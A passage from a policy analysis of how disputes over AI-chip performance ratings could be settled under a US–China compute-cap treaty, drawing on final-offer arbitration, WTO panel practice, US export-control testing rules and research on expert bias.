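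It does bring offers closer, but only up to a point. Henry Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, worked out how far. In a chip dispute, let a be the owner's offer and b the challenger's higher one. Neither knows exactly what the expert will measure. The owner wins if the measurement falls below the midpoint of the two offers, and P is the probability of that:

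expected rating = a × P + b × (1 − P)

By lowering a, the owner would get a better rating if it won, but it would also lower the midpoint and so reduce its chance of winning. The challenger faces the same choice in reverse. If both care only about the average result, they stop where neither can gain by moving. Their offers then lie at equal distances on either side of the measurement they expect, and each has an even chance of winning. If the possible measurements follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, which describes how uncertain they are about the test, the distance between the offers is:

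b − a = s × √(2π) ≈ 2.5 × s

Suppose both governments expect a measurement of about 0.72. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the offers would be about 0.695 and 0.745. If it were 0.06, they would be 0.645 and 0.795, almost as far apart as the real claims about the 910C. Under this rule, the two sides therefore make close offers when both can predict the test well, which is also when they could most easily settle without an expert. Publishing the test procedure in advance would reduce uncertainty and help under any rule.

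Farber also found that the party more afraid of losing makes a more moderate offer, so it wins more often but with a less favourable figure. A government that could not risk a sudden breach of its cap would be at a disadvantage.

The larger problem is that a chip's speed, unlike a wage, has a true value for an arbitrator to find. If the expert measures 0.72 and must choose 0.77, China loses the right to about 90,000 chips because of a number that the expert believes to be wrong. That would be hard to defend in Beijing, or in Washington if the chip were American. Final offers would make more sense for a question without a true answer, such as how much weight memory should have in the rating of a new design. Both governments would then have a reason to propose something reasonable. But they would also be letting an outsider choose between two policies, which is much more than either would expect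 from an engineer who tests chips.

For disputes about speed, adopting the expert's measurement is the better rule, perhaps with a narrow splitting limit for small gaps. Its remaining weakness is that a government can make an absurd claim and lose only time. Metal traders discourage this by charging the party whose claim was further from the expert's result, but a laboratory fee would hardly deter a government with billions of dollars' worth of chips at stake. Publishing both claims next to the expert's result might work better, at least if the government expects to need the other side's trust when the next chip is rated.

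## Arbitration panels on the World Trade Organization model

An engineer can measure how fast an Ascend 910C runs, but has no authority to decide whether disabled cores count or what the treaty means by "chip". Arbitrators could rule on both the speed and these questions, and their ruling would bind both sides. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main rules of world trade, has run a similar system since 1995. The United States and China are both members and have often used it against each other. WTO panels have never rated a chip for a treaty, so their record is only indirect evidence of how arbitration would work under a compute cap.

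### From complaint to retaliation

A WTO case begins when one government asks another for consultations. If these don't settle the matter within 60 days, the complaining government can request a panel from the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all WTO members. The defending government can block the first request and usually does. On 24 November 2026, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on extra American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If the complaining government asks again at a later meeting, it gets a panel.

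A panel normally has three members. If the two sides cannot agree on them within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose. The panel reads written arguments, usually holds two hearings, shows both sides a draft and then publishes its report. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court with seven seats.

A government that loses has a "reasonable period" to change its rules, and a further panel can check whether it has done so. If it hasn't, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators set the amount of retaliation if the two sides disagree.

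Two cases show how long this takes. The United States, Japan and Taiwan brought the first against the European Union in 2008, over tariffs on electronic products. China brought the second on 26 March 2024, against American subsidies that include tax credits for electric vehicles (US Trade Representative's web page *Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act*). Trade Law Daily's *WTO Establishes Dispute Panel in China-US IRA Dispute* (2024) reports that China got its panel on 23 September, at its second request.

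| Stage | Official limit | Electronics case | Tax credits case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complaint to creation of the panel | 60 days of talks, then two meetings | 4 months | 6 months |
| Creation of the panel to published report | 9 months | 23 months | 16 months |
| Adoption of the report, if nobody appeals | 60 days | 36 days | The United States appealed |
| Appeal | 60 to 90 days | None | No end in sight |
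| Time to comply | 15 months, as a guideline | 9 months | Not reached |

A case is supposed to take about a year without an appeal and 15 months with one. The electronics case took almost 28 months from the first complaint to the adoption of the report, and the European Union then had until the end of June 2011 to comply. Cases that reach retaliation take much longer. China complained about American anti-dumping methods in December 2013, and arbitrators did not set the amount of its retaliation, about $3.6 billion a year, until November 2019.

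### Reverse consensus

A WTO panel only makes recommendations, which become binding when the members adopt its report. Under the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), members adopted reports by consensus, so the losing government could block a report by objecting. The WTO reversed this rule. Its members now adopt a report unless every member present opposes it, so a report fails only if the winning government opposes it too.

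The same rule applies to a second request for a panel and to permission to retaliate. A defending government can therefore delay a case at the start, but it cannot stop the case by voting against it or by staying away, as Russia did from the New START commission.

Reverse consensus would work even in a treaty with only two parties. If a panel rated the 910C at 0.77 H100-equivalents, the rating would stand unless the United States joined China in rejecting it. The drafters could reach the same result more simply by making the panel's decision binding as soon as it is issued.

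The WTO kept ordinary consensus for appointing Appellate Body members, and this exception later allowed one government to shut down the appeal stage.

### How panels deal with technical facts

Most panellists are trade lawyers, diplomats or former officials. A panel can ask any person or organisation for information. It can also consult scientists, individually or as a formal review group, but it makes the decision itself.

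For example, Japan restricted imports of American apples because it feared fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. Its rules included a 500-metre buffer zone around each exporting orchard. The United States argued that ripe, healthy fruit does not spread the disease. The panel sent written questions to four experts, met with them and the parties, and concluded in 2003 that the risk was negligible and the restrictions were out of proportion to it. Japan appealed and lost. A second panel ruled in 2005 that Japan had not changed its rules enough, and the two governments settled soon afterwards.

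A chip panel could work the same way, with a laboratory timing the chip and the arbitrators deciding what the result means under the treaty. The experts must be impartial. In a dispute over hormones in beef, the Appellate Body faulted a panel for choosing two experts who were not sufficiently impartial.

WTO panels may also draw an unfavourable conclusion when a government withholds evidence. The Appellate Body ruled this in a 1999 case about Canadian aircraft subsidies, in which it also held that governments must answer a panel's requests for information. If China refused to hand over samples of a disputed chip, arbitrators with this power could infer that the chip was faster than China had declared.

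The burden of proof would cause more trouble. At the WTO, the complaining government must first make a plausible case, but in a chip dispute the complainant would normally be the challenger, and the owner would have most of the evidence. It would be fairer to require the owner to justify its declared rating once the challenger has given a reason to doubt it.

### The 2010 ruling on electronic products

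The electronics case is the closest match to a disputed chip rating, because the two sides disagreed about how to treat products that had changed since they signed the Information Technology Agreement of 1996. That agreement abolished tariffs on a list of products. *Panel Report on EC–IT Products* (Conconi and Howse, 2012) explains that the list included written descriptions as well as customs codes, partly because official codes lag behind technology.

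By the mid-2000s, computer screens could also show video from other sources, television set-top boxes could record programmes, and office printers could copy and scan. The European Union reclassified some of these as consumer goods and charged duties of up to 14%. American exports of the three products to Europe were worth about $7 billion a year.

One of the distinctions closely resembled a chip threshold. For some machines that combined printing, copying and faxing, the European tariff depended on whether they could copy more than 12 pages per minute. That speed was easy to measure, but the governments disagreed about whether a fast copying function made a printer count as a photocopier under a commitment made in 1996.

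The European Union argued that it had based its promises on assumptions about the technology of the time and could reclassify a product that acquired new functions. It wanted governments to review the list before extending it to such products. The complainants replied that the agreement would then soon cover almost nothing. The panel agreed with them, ruling that a product that fitted the description stayed duty-free even if it could do something extra, unless the European Union had written a limit into its promise. But it accepted that new functions might sometimes change a product's whole character and justify a different classification.

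A similar rule in a compute treaty would prevent chipmakers from taking an accelerator out of the count by adding a video output and selling it as a graphics card. But the panel's answer was either "covered" or "not covered", not a number. A similar panel could decide that a new chip with slow arithmetic and very fast memory was an accelerator, but it would still need a formula to rate the chip.

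The panel reached its answer mainly by studying the meanings of words. Its report, published by the WTO, runs to well over 400 pages and cites the Shorter Oxford and McGraw-Hill dictionaries. Several pages discuss the word "for". The promise covered flat panel displays "for" products in the agreement, and the parties disagreed about whether a screen that also accepted other signals was still "for" a computer.

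Conconi and Howse approve of the result but criticise part of the reasoning. They call it extraordinary that the panel treated the purpose of the Information Technology Agreement as irrelevant to the meaning of the promises. The same approach would work badly for chips, since whether memory should count can't be settled by consulting a dictionary. A compute treaty should therefore state its purpose and instruct arbitrators to interpret its definitions in light of that purpose.

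The European Union did not appeal. On 15 October 2010 it told the WTO that it would comply, according to the European Commission. It had adopted one of the disputed rules on screens in March 2005, more than six years before its deadline for compliance.

### Appeals to a court with no judges

American governments had long complained that the Appellate Body invented obligations that no member had agreed to. The United States began blocking all new appointments in 2017. Each appeal needs three judges, and on 10 December 2019 two of the last three finished their terms. All seven seats are now empty.

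Governments can still appeal, and the members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending. There are no judges to hear appeals, so a losing government can block a report indefinitely by appealing, which restores the veto that reverse consensus was meant to remove. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

The United States used it in the tax credits case. The panel ruled for China in a report released on 30 January 2026. When members were due to adopt the report, the chair took it off the agenda because the United States had appealed, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. China complained that the appeal had gone to a body that does not function.

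On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the seats on its Appellate Body. The WTO reports that this was the 102nd such proposal and that the United States again refused. The American delegation said it had identified 56 examples of the Appellate Body exceeding its powers between 2000 and 2019.

Reform of WTO dispute settlement is not close. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams, 2026) calls dispute settlement a "footnote" at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) finds that the talks in October had many ideas but little prospect of agreement. One idea under discussion is to make panel reports final, with no appeal.

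Some members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in 2020 with 19 participants, counting the European Union as one (Zhou, in *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system*). Participants promise in advance to take appeals against each other to arbitration. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each case, normally within 90 days, and their decision binds both sides.

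Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the arrangement to 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China as a participant but not the United States, and only Cambodia has joined since.

The arrangement has seen little use, with only two awards in five years. The first was in a dispute between the European Union and Colombia about frozen fries (Pauwelyn, 2023, *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*). The second came in July 2025, when the European Union won most of its appeal against China over Chinese court orders in patent disputes (Aceris Law). But participants can also accept a panel's report without appealing, and each knows that an appeal would lead to a real decision.

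None of this helps in a case between the United States and China, since the arrangement applies only among its participants. The lesson for a compute treaty is to let no party control the appointment of judges. The safest design would have no appeal, or would let the panel's rating apply while an appeal is pending.

### China's complaint about chip export controls

The WTO already has a US-Chinese dispute about accelerators. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the software and machines for making them. The rules also reached foreign manufacturers that use American technology, as *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability* explains. China asked for WTO consultations on 12 December.

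Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, describes China's complaint that the United States treats it worse than other countries, which GATT's Article I forbids, and restricts the quantity of exports, which Article XI forbids. China says that the American control list has about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements, and that a trader may need up to 29 steps to comply. In China's view, the controls' real aim is to preserve an American lead in technology.

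The United States answered that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security, according to the National Law Review's *Chips Chatter*. GATT's Article XXI allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including when the action concerns trade that supplies a military establishment or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long held that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies, and that a panel can only note that a government has invoked it.

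Panels have ruled differently on security defences. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. On 9 December 2022, three days before China's chip complaint, another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed that report to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeal.

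China expanded its chip complaint in February 2023, September 2023 and January 2025, but Jaffe notes that it had still not gone to a panel. The case was still in consultations more than three years after it began, although China could have had a panel within months. China may have seen little point in winning a report that the United States would appeal. It may also prefer to avoid a ruling on the exception, since it restricts some of its own exports, including rare earths.

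Jaffe considers both the complaint and the security defence a close call. He expects that a ruling either way would drive at least one of the two countries further from the WTO. Even a clear ruling for China would not settle any chip's rating, because the panel would be deciding whether the United States may restrict exports at all.

### Could a compute treaty leave out the security exception?

Governments could easily, as a legal matter, write a compute treaty without a security exception. Arms control agreements generally have no exception that would let a party ignore a limit while remaining a member. A broad exception would make no sense in a compute treaty, because the whole agreement would concern national security and either government could invoke the exception against any rating it disliked.

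The drafters would have to stop governments from using the security exception to justify exceeding the cap, to deny that arbitrators can review their decisions, or to withhold information the arbitrators need. Article XXI also lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. An owner could use such a clause to refuse samples of a military chip without disputing the panel's authority.

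Both governments would find this last right the hardest to give up. A compromise might let the owner keep its design files secret but require it to provide chips for timing tests. If the owner refused to provide them, the arbitrators could adopt the challenger's rating.

The treaty would also have to prevent governments from opting out of arbitration when they join. *The Dispute Settlement Mechanisms in Major Multilateral Treaties* (Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang, 2018) identifies treaties that allow a state to declare that it does not consider itself bound by the dispute clause. If either the United States or China made such a declaration, the panel would have no disputes to decide.

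The drafters could not realistically leave out a right to withdraw. The ABM Treaty allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and the United States left that way in 2002. New START had a similar clause with three months' notice. Without a security exception, a government that found a rating intolerable would have to leave the whole treaty to escape it, and would lose the limits on the other side's chips as well. It would give up much more than if it could invoke an exception, which would probably deter withdrawal over one chip but would not deter a government that already wanted to leave.

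### The case for arbitration

Arbitrators can settle the whole dispute, including whether it is about facts or law. India and Pakistan spent years arguing over that question because they had a separate body for each kind of dispute. A panel also gives reasons for its rulings, which can guide the rating of later chips. If a panel ruled that recoverable cores count toward a chip's rating, for example, chipmakers could design their next products accordingly, and the two governments would have less to argue about.

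A government can also accept an unwelcome result more easily if somebody else decided it. The European Union's members were divided over the duties on screens, and complying with a ruling was probably easier than admitting a mistake. Rulings can also help governments negotiate. A panel circulated its report on Turkish restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles on 28 July 2026, and Turkey and China have since jointly asked the WTO to postpone the report's adoption until 17 December while they look for a settlement.

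There is some interest in China in borrowing from this system for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites the WTO's binding procedure as a source of insights for designing "transparent, impartial, and enforceable dispute resolution mechanisms". The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and contributors came from companies including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE.

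The report is weak evidence about what Beijing would sign. It is not a statement of government policy, and it proposes a framework centred on the United Nations rather than a treaty between two powers. Its passage on trade praises the WTO's procedure without mentioning that the Appellate Body has stopped working. Still, the report suggests that binding dispute settlement for AI is a respectable idea among Chinese experts.

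### Delay, legalism and enforcement

Delay would do more harm under a compute cap than in most trade disputes. Suppose the 910C kept a rating of 0.61 for the 28 months that the electronics case took, when the correct figure was 0.77. A Chinese stockpile that just filled a cap of one million H100-equivalents would really contain about 1.26 million. Over 28 months, the extra 0.26 million would provide as much computing as a full legal stockpile does in about seven months:

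0.26 × 28 months ≈ 7.3 months

WTO remedies generally apply only to the future, so under the same rule China would keep whatever it had gained from those seven months. A government that expected to lose would therefore have an incentive to delay. A treaty could remove this incentive by deducting the excess from the loser's later allowance.

Much of the delay at the WTO is avoidable. In the electronics case, the panel's members were appointed four months after the panel was created, and the draft ruling came eleven months after the last hearing. A list of arbitrators agreed in advance and a two-month deadline for the draft would have saved about a year. A chip dispute should also need far fewer than 400 pages.

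Legalism is harder to fix with deadlines. Once lawyers run a case, they tend to argue about any word that might help their side, and engineers who could have agreed on a test in a week may end up testifying about the meaning of "peak". Panels should therefore send questions purely about speed to a laboratory and rule only on how to interpret the treaty.

The WTO model's most serious weakness is enforcement. In 2001 the WTO's members adopted a ruling against American anti-dumping duties on Japanese steel. The United States corrected the way it calculated the duties, but complying with the rest of the ruling required Congress to change a law. The American progress report for January 2023 has a document number ending in 235 (USTR's *Statements by the United States* (2023)). In November 2026, 25 years after the ruling, the United States was still filing progress reports.

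China and the United States can hurt each other by retaliating, which a small country could hardly do to either. But retaliation suits trade better than arms control. The nearest equivalent to a retaliatory tariff would be to let the United States exceed its own cap by the same 0.26 million H100-equivalents. This would restore the balance between the two countries but also double the computing power above the treaty's limits. Tariffs or a suspension of chip sales would avoid that, but both governments already use such measures against each other without anyone's permission, so the threat of more might not be much of a deterrent.

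## Finding neutral experts when US and Chinese firms hold the knowledge

A secretariat, an outside expert and an arbitration panel would all need engineers whom both governments trust. But most people who understand the disputed chips work for Nvidia, AMD, Google or Huawei, or for companies that trade with them. Nobody has yet recruited a neutral team to rate chips for a treaty, so we can only infer from candidates' current work who would be suitable.

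### What a rater has to know

A rater must first understand the chip's architecture: how many cores it has, how much each can do per clock cycle, and how memory and links supply them with data. An engineer who knows this can calculate a nominal rating and notice when a declared figure doesn't fit the design. Running the chip well takes software skills, especially with compilers, the programs that translate code into the chip's instructions. Somebody must also design the test by choosing the workloads and working out the margin of error. If the challenger suspects hidden cores, an inspector has to open the package, strip the silicon layer by layer and photograph it under a microscope.

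Few organisations have all these skills. An inspector can count the cores on a die without knowing how to program them to run at full capacity, and a programmer who times a multiplication can't detect a core that the maker has switched off.

| Skill | Who has it outside the United States and China | What ties them to either country |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Arm and Graphcore (Britain), TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), imec (Belgium) | American customers, sales in China, US export law |
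| Compilers and other software | Supercomputing centres and universities in Europe and Japan | Mostly American hardware, some research money from chipmakers |
| Test design | National measurement institutes, supercomputing centres | Few commercial ties, but most of their governments are American allies |
| Chip inspection | TechInsights (Canada), smaller laboratories in Europe and Japan | Chipmakers as customers, and a Chinese ban on TechInsights |

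### Companies in the supply chain

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are among the few producers of high-bandwidth memory, and ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. This concentration would help inspectors track chips but is less useful for rating them. TSMC sees a chip's layout and could count its cores, but it doesn't need to know how fast the customer's software runs, and ASML knows even less about the finished product.

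These companies also have a lot to lose. TSMC earns most of its revenue from North American customers. SK Hynix sells much of its best memory to Nvidia and has a large factory in Wuxi, China, so either government could hurt it. Any contract manufacturer that showed a customer's design to a treaty body would risk losing that customer. Beijing also claims Taiwan as its own territory, so it would hardly accept a Taiwanese engineer as a citizen of a neutral state.

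TSMC's knowledge of Huawei's products is also becoming outdated. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects the newer Ascend 950 to depend much more on another manufacturer.

American law applies to these firms wherever they are. On 19 November 2026 the United States issued a rule that kept the worldwide scope of its controls on advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also narrowed the ways foreign manufacturers, and the companies that package and test chips for them, can show that a customer's chip is not restricted. Washington can therefore change what a packaging company in Taiwan or South Korea is allowed to do, and it doesn't have to ask that company's government first.

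Britain has good chip designers, but foreign investors have bought most of the best-known firms. Graphcore, which designed AI accelerators in Bristol, stopped selling in China in 2023 because of American export rules. Japan's SoftBank, which also controls Arm and has invested heavily in OpenAI, bought Graphcore the next year. A fund backed by Chinese state money bought the graphics designer Imagination Technologies in 2017, and Intel bought Codeplay, an Edinburgh compiler company, in 2022.

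But a treaty body might need only about twenty people, and it could hire people who have left these companies. That seems more realistic than finding a whole company with no ties to either side.

### Research centres and measurement institutes

Europe's large supercomputing centres have more of the practical skill. The Jülich centre in Germany runs about 24,000 Nvidia chips, the Swiss national centre more than 10,000, and a Finnish site about 12,000 from AMD. Staff at these centres test whether a new machine reaches the speed in the contract before accepting it, so they are used to checking a supplier's claims. But few of them have worked with Huawei's chips, and some of the Europeans who know Huawei's software best have worked at its research centres in Edinburgh and Zurich.

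The Belgian research institute imec knows a great deal about chip manufacturing. But it earns most of its income from industry, and its partners include Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

National measurement institutes have the fewest commercial ties. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Germany's PTB and Switzerland's METAS maintain standards for units such as the kilogram and the volt. Under a 1999 arrangement, institutes around the world, including those of the US and China, recognise each other's measurements. To support this, several institutes measure the same object, and a pilot laboratory compares and publishes their results. American and Chinese government scientists therefore already have an established way to check whether their measurements agree.

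Measurement institutes have no agreed unit for the speed of an AI chip, and they would have to learn how to program the chips. They are also government bodies, and China might object to those of America's allies. Switzerland's METAS would be easier to accept. A measurement institute could run the test and keep the records while programmers on loan from supercomputing centres write the software.

### Between American and Chinese law

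A laboratory in a third country could get into legal trouble for testing a Chinese chip. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, warned companies at home and abroad about Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It said the chips' makers had probably broken American export rules, so using the chips could lead to fines or prison. The bureau's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) makes an exception for anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse the capabilities of "an individual IC", or integrated circuit. That exception would probably cover cutting open one 910C, but it is less clear that it would cover running workloads on thirty of them for a month.

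BIS soon removed the words "anywhere in the world" from its press release but kept the guidance (Export Compliance Daily, *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance*, 2025). China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who carried out the American restrictions or helped enforce them risked breaking Chinese law (Wang, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*, 2025). A Swiss laboratory might therefore face American penalties for testing a batch of 910Cs, or Chinese penalties for refusing to test them because of the American rules. A compute treaty would have to exempt its raters from both countries' rules.

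TechInsights has the best public record of inspecting Huawei's accelerators. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had analysed the 910C's components, having studied the 910B the year before. On 3 October, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples.

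Six days later China barred TechInsights from doing business with anyone in the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). The ban also covers nine subsidiaries, and the entry in Global Trade Alert's *China* gives no end date. The timing suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the findings were the reason. Other laboratories will have noticed that publishing an unwelcome result can get them barred from China.

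### Help from the owner's engineers

Even a skilled outside team may not reach a chip's full performance without the maker's help. In 2023 Nvidia reported that better software alone had raised the H100's scores in MLPerf, the best-known AI benchmark, by up to 54% in about half a year. Fewer outsiders have programmed Huawei's chips than Nvidia's, so the gap between a first attempt and a well-tuned program could be just as large.

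Unequal skill would distort a measured rating even if every tester were honest. Suppose a European team got an H100 to 90% of its peak speed and a 910C to only 75%, although Huawei's own engineers could have reached 90%. The rating would be:

0.77 × (0.75 ÷ 0.90) = 0.64

The testers may need help from Huawei's engineers to reach a higher score on its chips, but Huawei would have no reason to give it. With a lower score, China could own about a quarter of a million more of these chips under a cap of one million H100-equivalents.

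The testers could partly get round this by taking the software from a working data centre, since an owner who might write slow code for a test would be unlikely to run it on a hundred thousand chips all year. Inspectors could copy the compiled programs when they picked the sample chips, and compare the test speeds with the data centre's logs. They could also check the results against the owner's published claims. Huawei's engineers have described in detail how fast their software processes prompts on the 910C, and a test result well below that speed would need an explanation.

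The owner's engineers could still answer questions, but only in writing, with copies to both governments. They would hand over their compiler and libraries before anyone chose the exact workloads, and stay away from the machines during the timed runs. The treaty body could also offer a prize to any outside programmer who beat the official score by more than, say, 3%. An owner could still hide a trick that it had never used in a data centre or described in public, but such a trick would not have given it any extra computing power.

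### The American testing rule of January 2026

The United States already requires independent testing of some accelerators, though for export licences rather than a treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Before then, BIS normally refused licences to sell chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

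The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is 15,824, well below the limit. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 20,912, only 0.4% below the limit. The government seems to have chosen which products it would allow to be sold, then set the limit to fit them. A tariff announced the same week uses even narrower ranges around the two products. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), it applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 or between 20,800 and 21,100, with a corresponding range of memory bandwidth for each.

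Before each shipment leaves the United States, a third-party laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. The laboratory may test a sample of its own choosing. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and be free of Chinese control. It may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its fee. These rules are sensible protections against a chipmaker selling a faster chip than its licence allows.

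The rule has obvious gaps as a model for a treaty. The exporter picks and pays the laboratory, the Chinese buyer has no say, and BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. That is not evidence that anyone pressured a laboratory, but a laboratory that held up a large shipment would know that BIS could end its business.

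IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from a Washington research institute, explains that testing the chips in the United States also lets the government collect its 25% share of each sale as an import tariff, because the chips are made abroad and must be imported for testing. The tariff could be worth up to about $6.75 billion by the memo's estimate.

The laboratory must certify that a chip's figures are "at or below" those in the licence application. A timing test alone cannot prove this, because it shows only that the chip can run at least as fast as it did in the test.

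CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, judged the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". This seems too harsh on the laboratory test, which takes place in the United States before the chips leave, but it may well be fair to the promises about how Chinese buyers will use them. The system has had little use so far. In July a BIS official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

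### Who runs the benchmarks

MLPerf belongs to MLCommons, an industry consortium. The consortium's founding board in 2020 had representatives from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, and one Harvard professor, so Chinese and American companies have already agreed on test rules in the same organisation. A company's own engineers usually run the tests on its own machines and submit the scores and the code. Other companies that have submitted results then check the submission before publication.

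MLPerf's review process works because companies want high scores and want to catch rivals who cheat. Under a compute cap, a chip's owner would want a low score. Rivals could read the submitted code and complain that it was slow, but they couldn't inspect faster code that the owner had chosen not to write. MLPerf is also voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

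In China, bodies close to the state have more influence over such tests. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to the industry ministry, organises the AISBench benchmark. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, developed another, FlagPerf, with chipmakers' help. The United States put the academy on its Entity List in March 2025, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled technology.

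China also has two official standards from 2026 for counting computing power, GB/T 47514 and YD/T 6693. Li and colleagues say such conventions serve to add up capacity nationwide. They convert theoretical 32-bit speeds into a total, with random checks of electricity and network meters. A treaty based on 16-bit speeds could not simply adopt that total.

Markets are producing ratings as well. Li and colleagues describe a planned futures contract from CME Group, the American exchange operator. Its unit is one hour of 16-bit arithmetic on an H100, and preset coefficients convert time on other chips into that unit. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills in a unit of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for an hour, so an H100 at full speed would produce about 3.2 units an hour. CME's coefficients are in effect chip ratings, and the businesses that set them answer to neither government.

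No rival government has a vote in any of these bodies, but much of their test code is public, so raters could still use it. They could take half their workloads from MLPerf and half from a Chinese suite, which would at least stop either side from saying that the other had written all the tests.

### Evidence of bias

*Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo, 2005) analysed how individual judges had voted since the court opened in 1946. If a state in a case has no judge of its own nationality on the bench, it may appoint one for that case. Judges voted for their home state about 90% of the time. They also tended to favour states about as rich as their own, and there was weaker evidence that they favoured states with similar political systems. China could cite these findings to object to a Dutch or Canadian engineer, whose country has much more in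 common with the United States than with China.

The 90% may overstate the effect of loyalty. Governments presumably appoint judges who already share their view of the law, and some of the home states must have had the better case. Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev (2017) avoided the first problem in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* with an experiment. They gave professional arbitrators a hypothetical dispute and randomly varied which side had supposedly appointed them. The arbitrators tended to favour the side they believed had appointed them, and their earlier opinions can't explain the difference because that side was chosen at random.

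An experiment with forensic experts is a closer comparison, because chip raters would also produce a number rather than a verdict. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to score how dangerous the same offenders were on two scales. The researchers led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, and the gap was larger on the scale that left more to personal judgement.

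None of these people were engineers, and timing a chip leaves less room for opinion than reading a psychiatric file. But raters would still have to make some choices, such as when to stop improving the software or whether to discard an odd result. The experiment suggests fixing as many of these choices as possible in advance and hiding from the raters which government is paying them, although they could usually guess from the chip.

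### The hormones ruling of 2008

The people who know most about a question have often already taken a position on it. The European Union banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, lost a WTO case over the ban in 1998, and then faced American and Canadian retaliation. In 2003 it adopted a new law based on new studies of the risk and argued that the retaliation should stop. A WTO panel consulted scientists about these studies.

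Two of them, Alan Boobis and Jacques Boisseau, had taken part in safety evaluations by an international expert committee, which had found that the hormones posed no danger when farmers used them properly. The European studies criticised those evaluations, so the panel was asking the two men to assess criticism of their own work.

In October 2008 the Appellate Body ruled that the experts' link to the committee raised justifiable doubts about their impartiality, and that the panel had treated the European Union unfairly by relying on them. It overturned the panel's main conclusions about the science but lacked the basis to reach its own, so after more than three years the dispute had not settled whether the new studies justified the ban.

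Applied to chips, the ruling would bar staff who issued a rating from advising on an appeal against it. It would also exclude Rahman and the Shenzhen researchers from a dispute over the 910C, although few outsiders have studied the chip's speed more closely. Because the field is so small, a strict rule could disqualify most of the people who understand the question. The treaty should therefore keep some qualified people out of routine ratings so that they are available for disputes.

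### Choosing the raters

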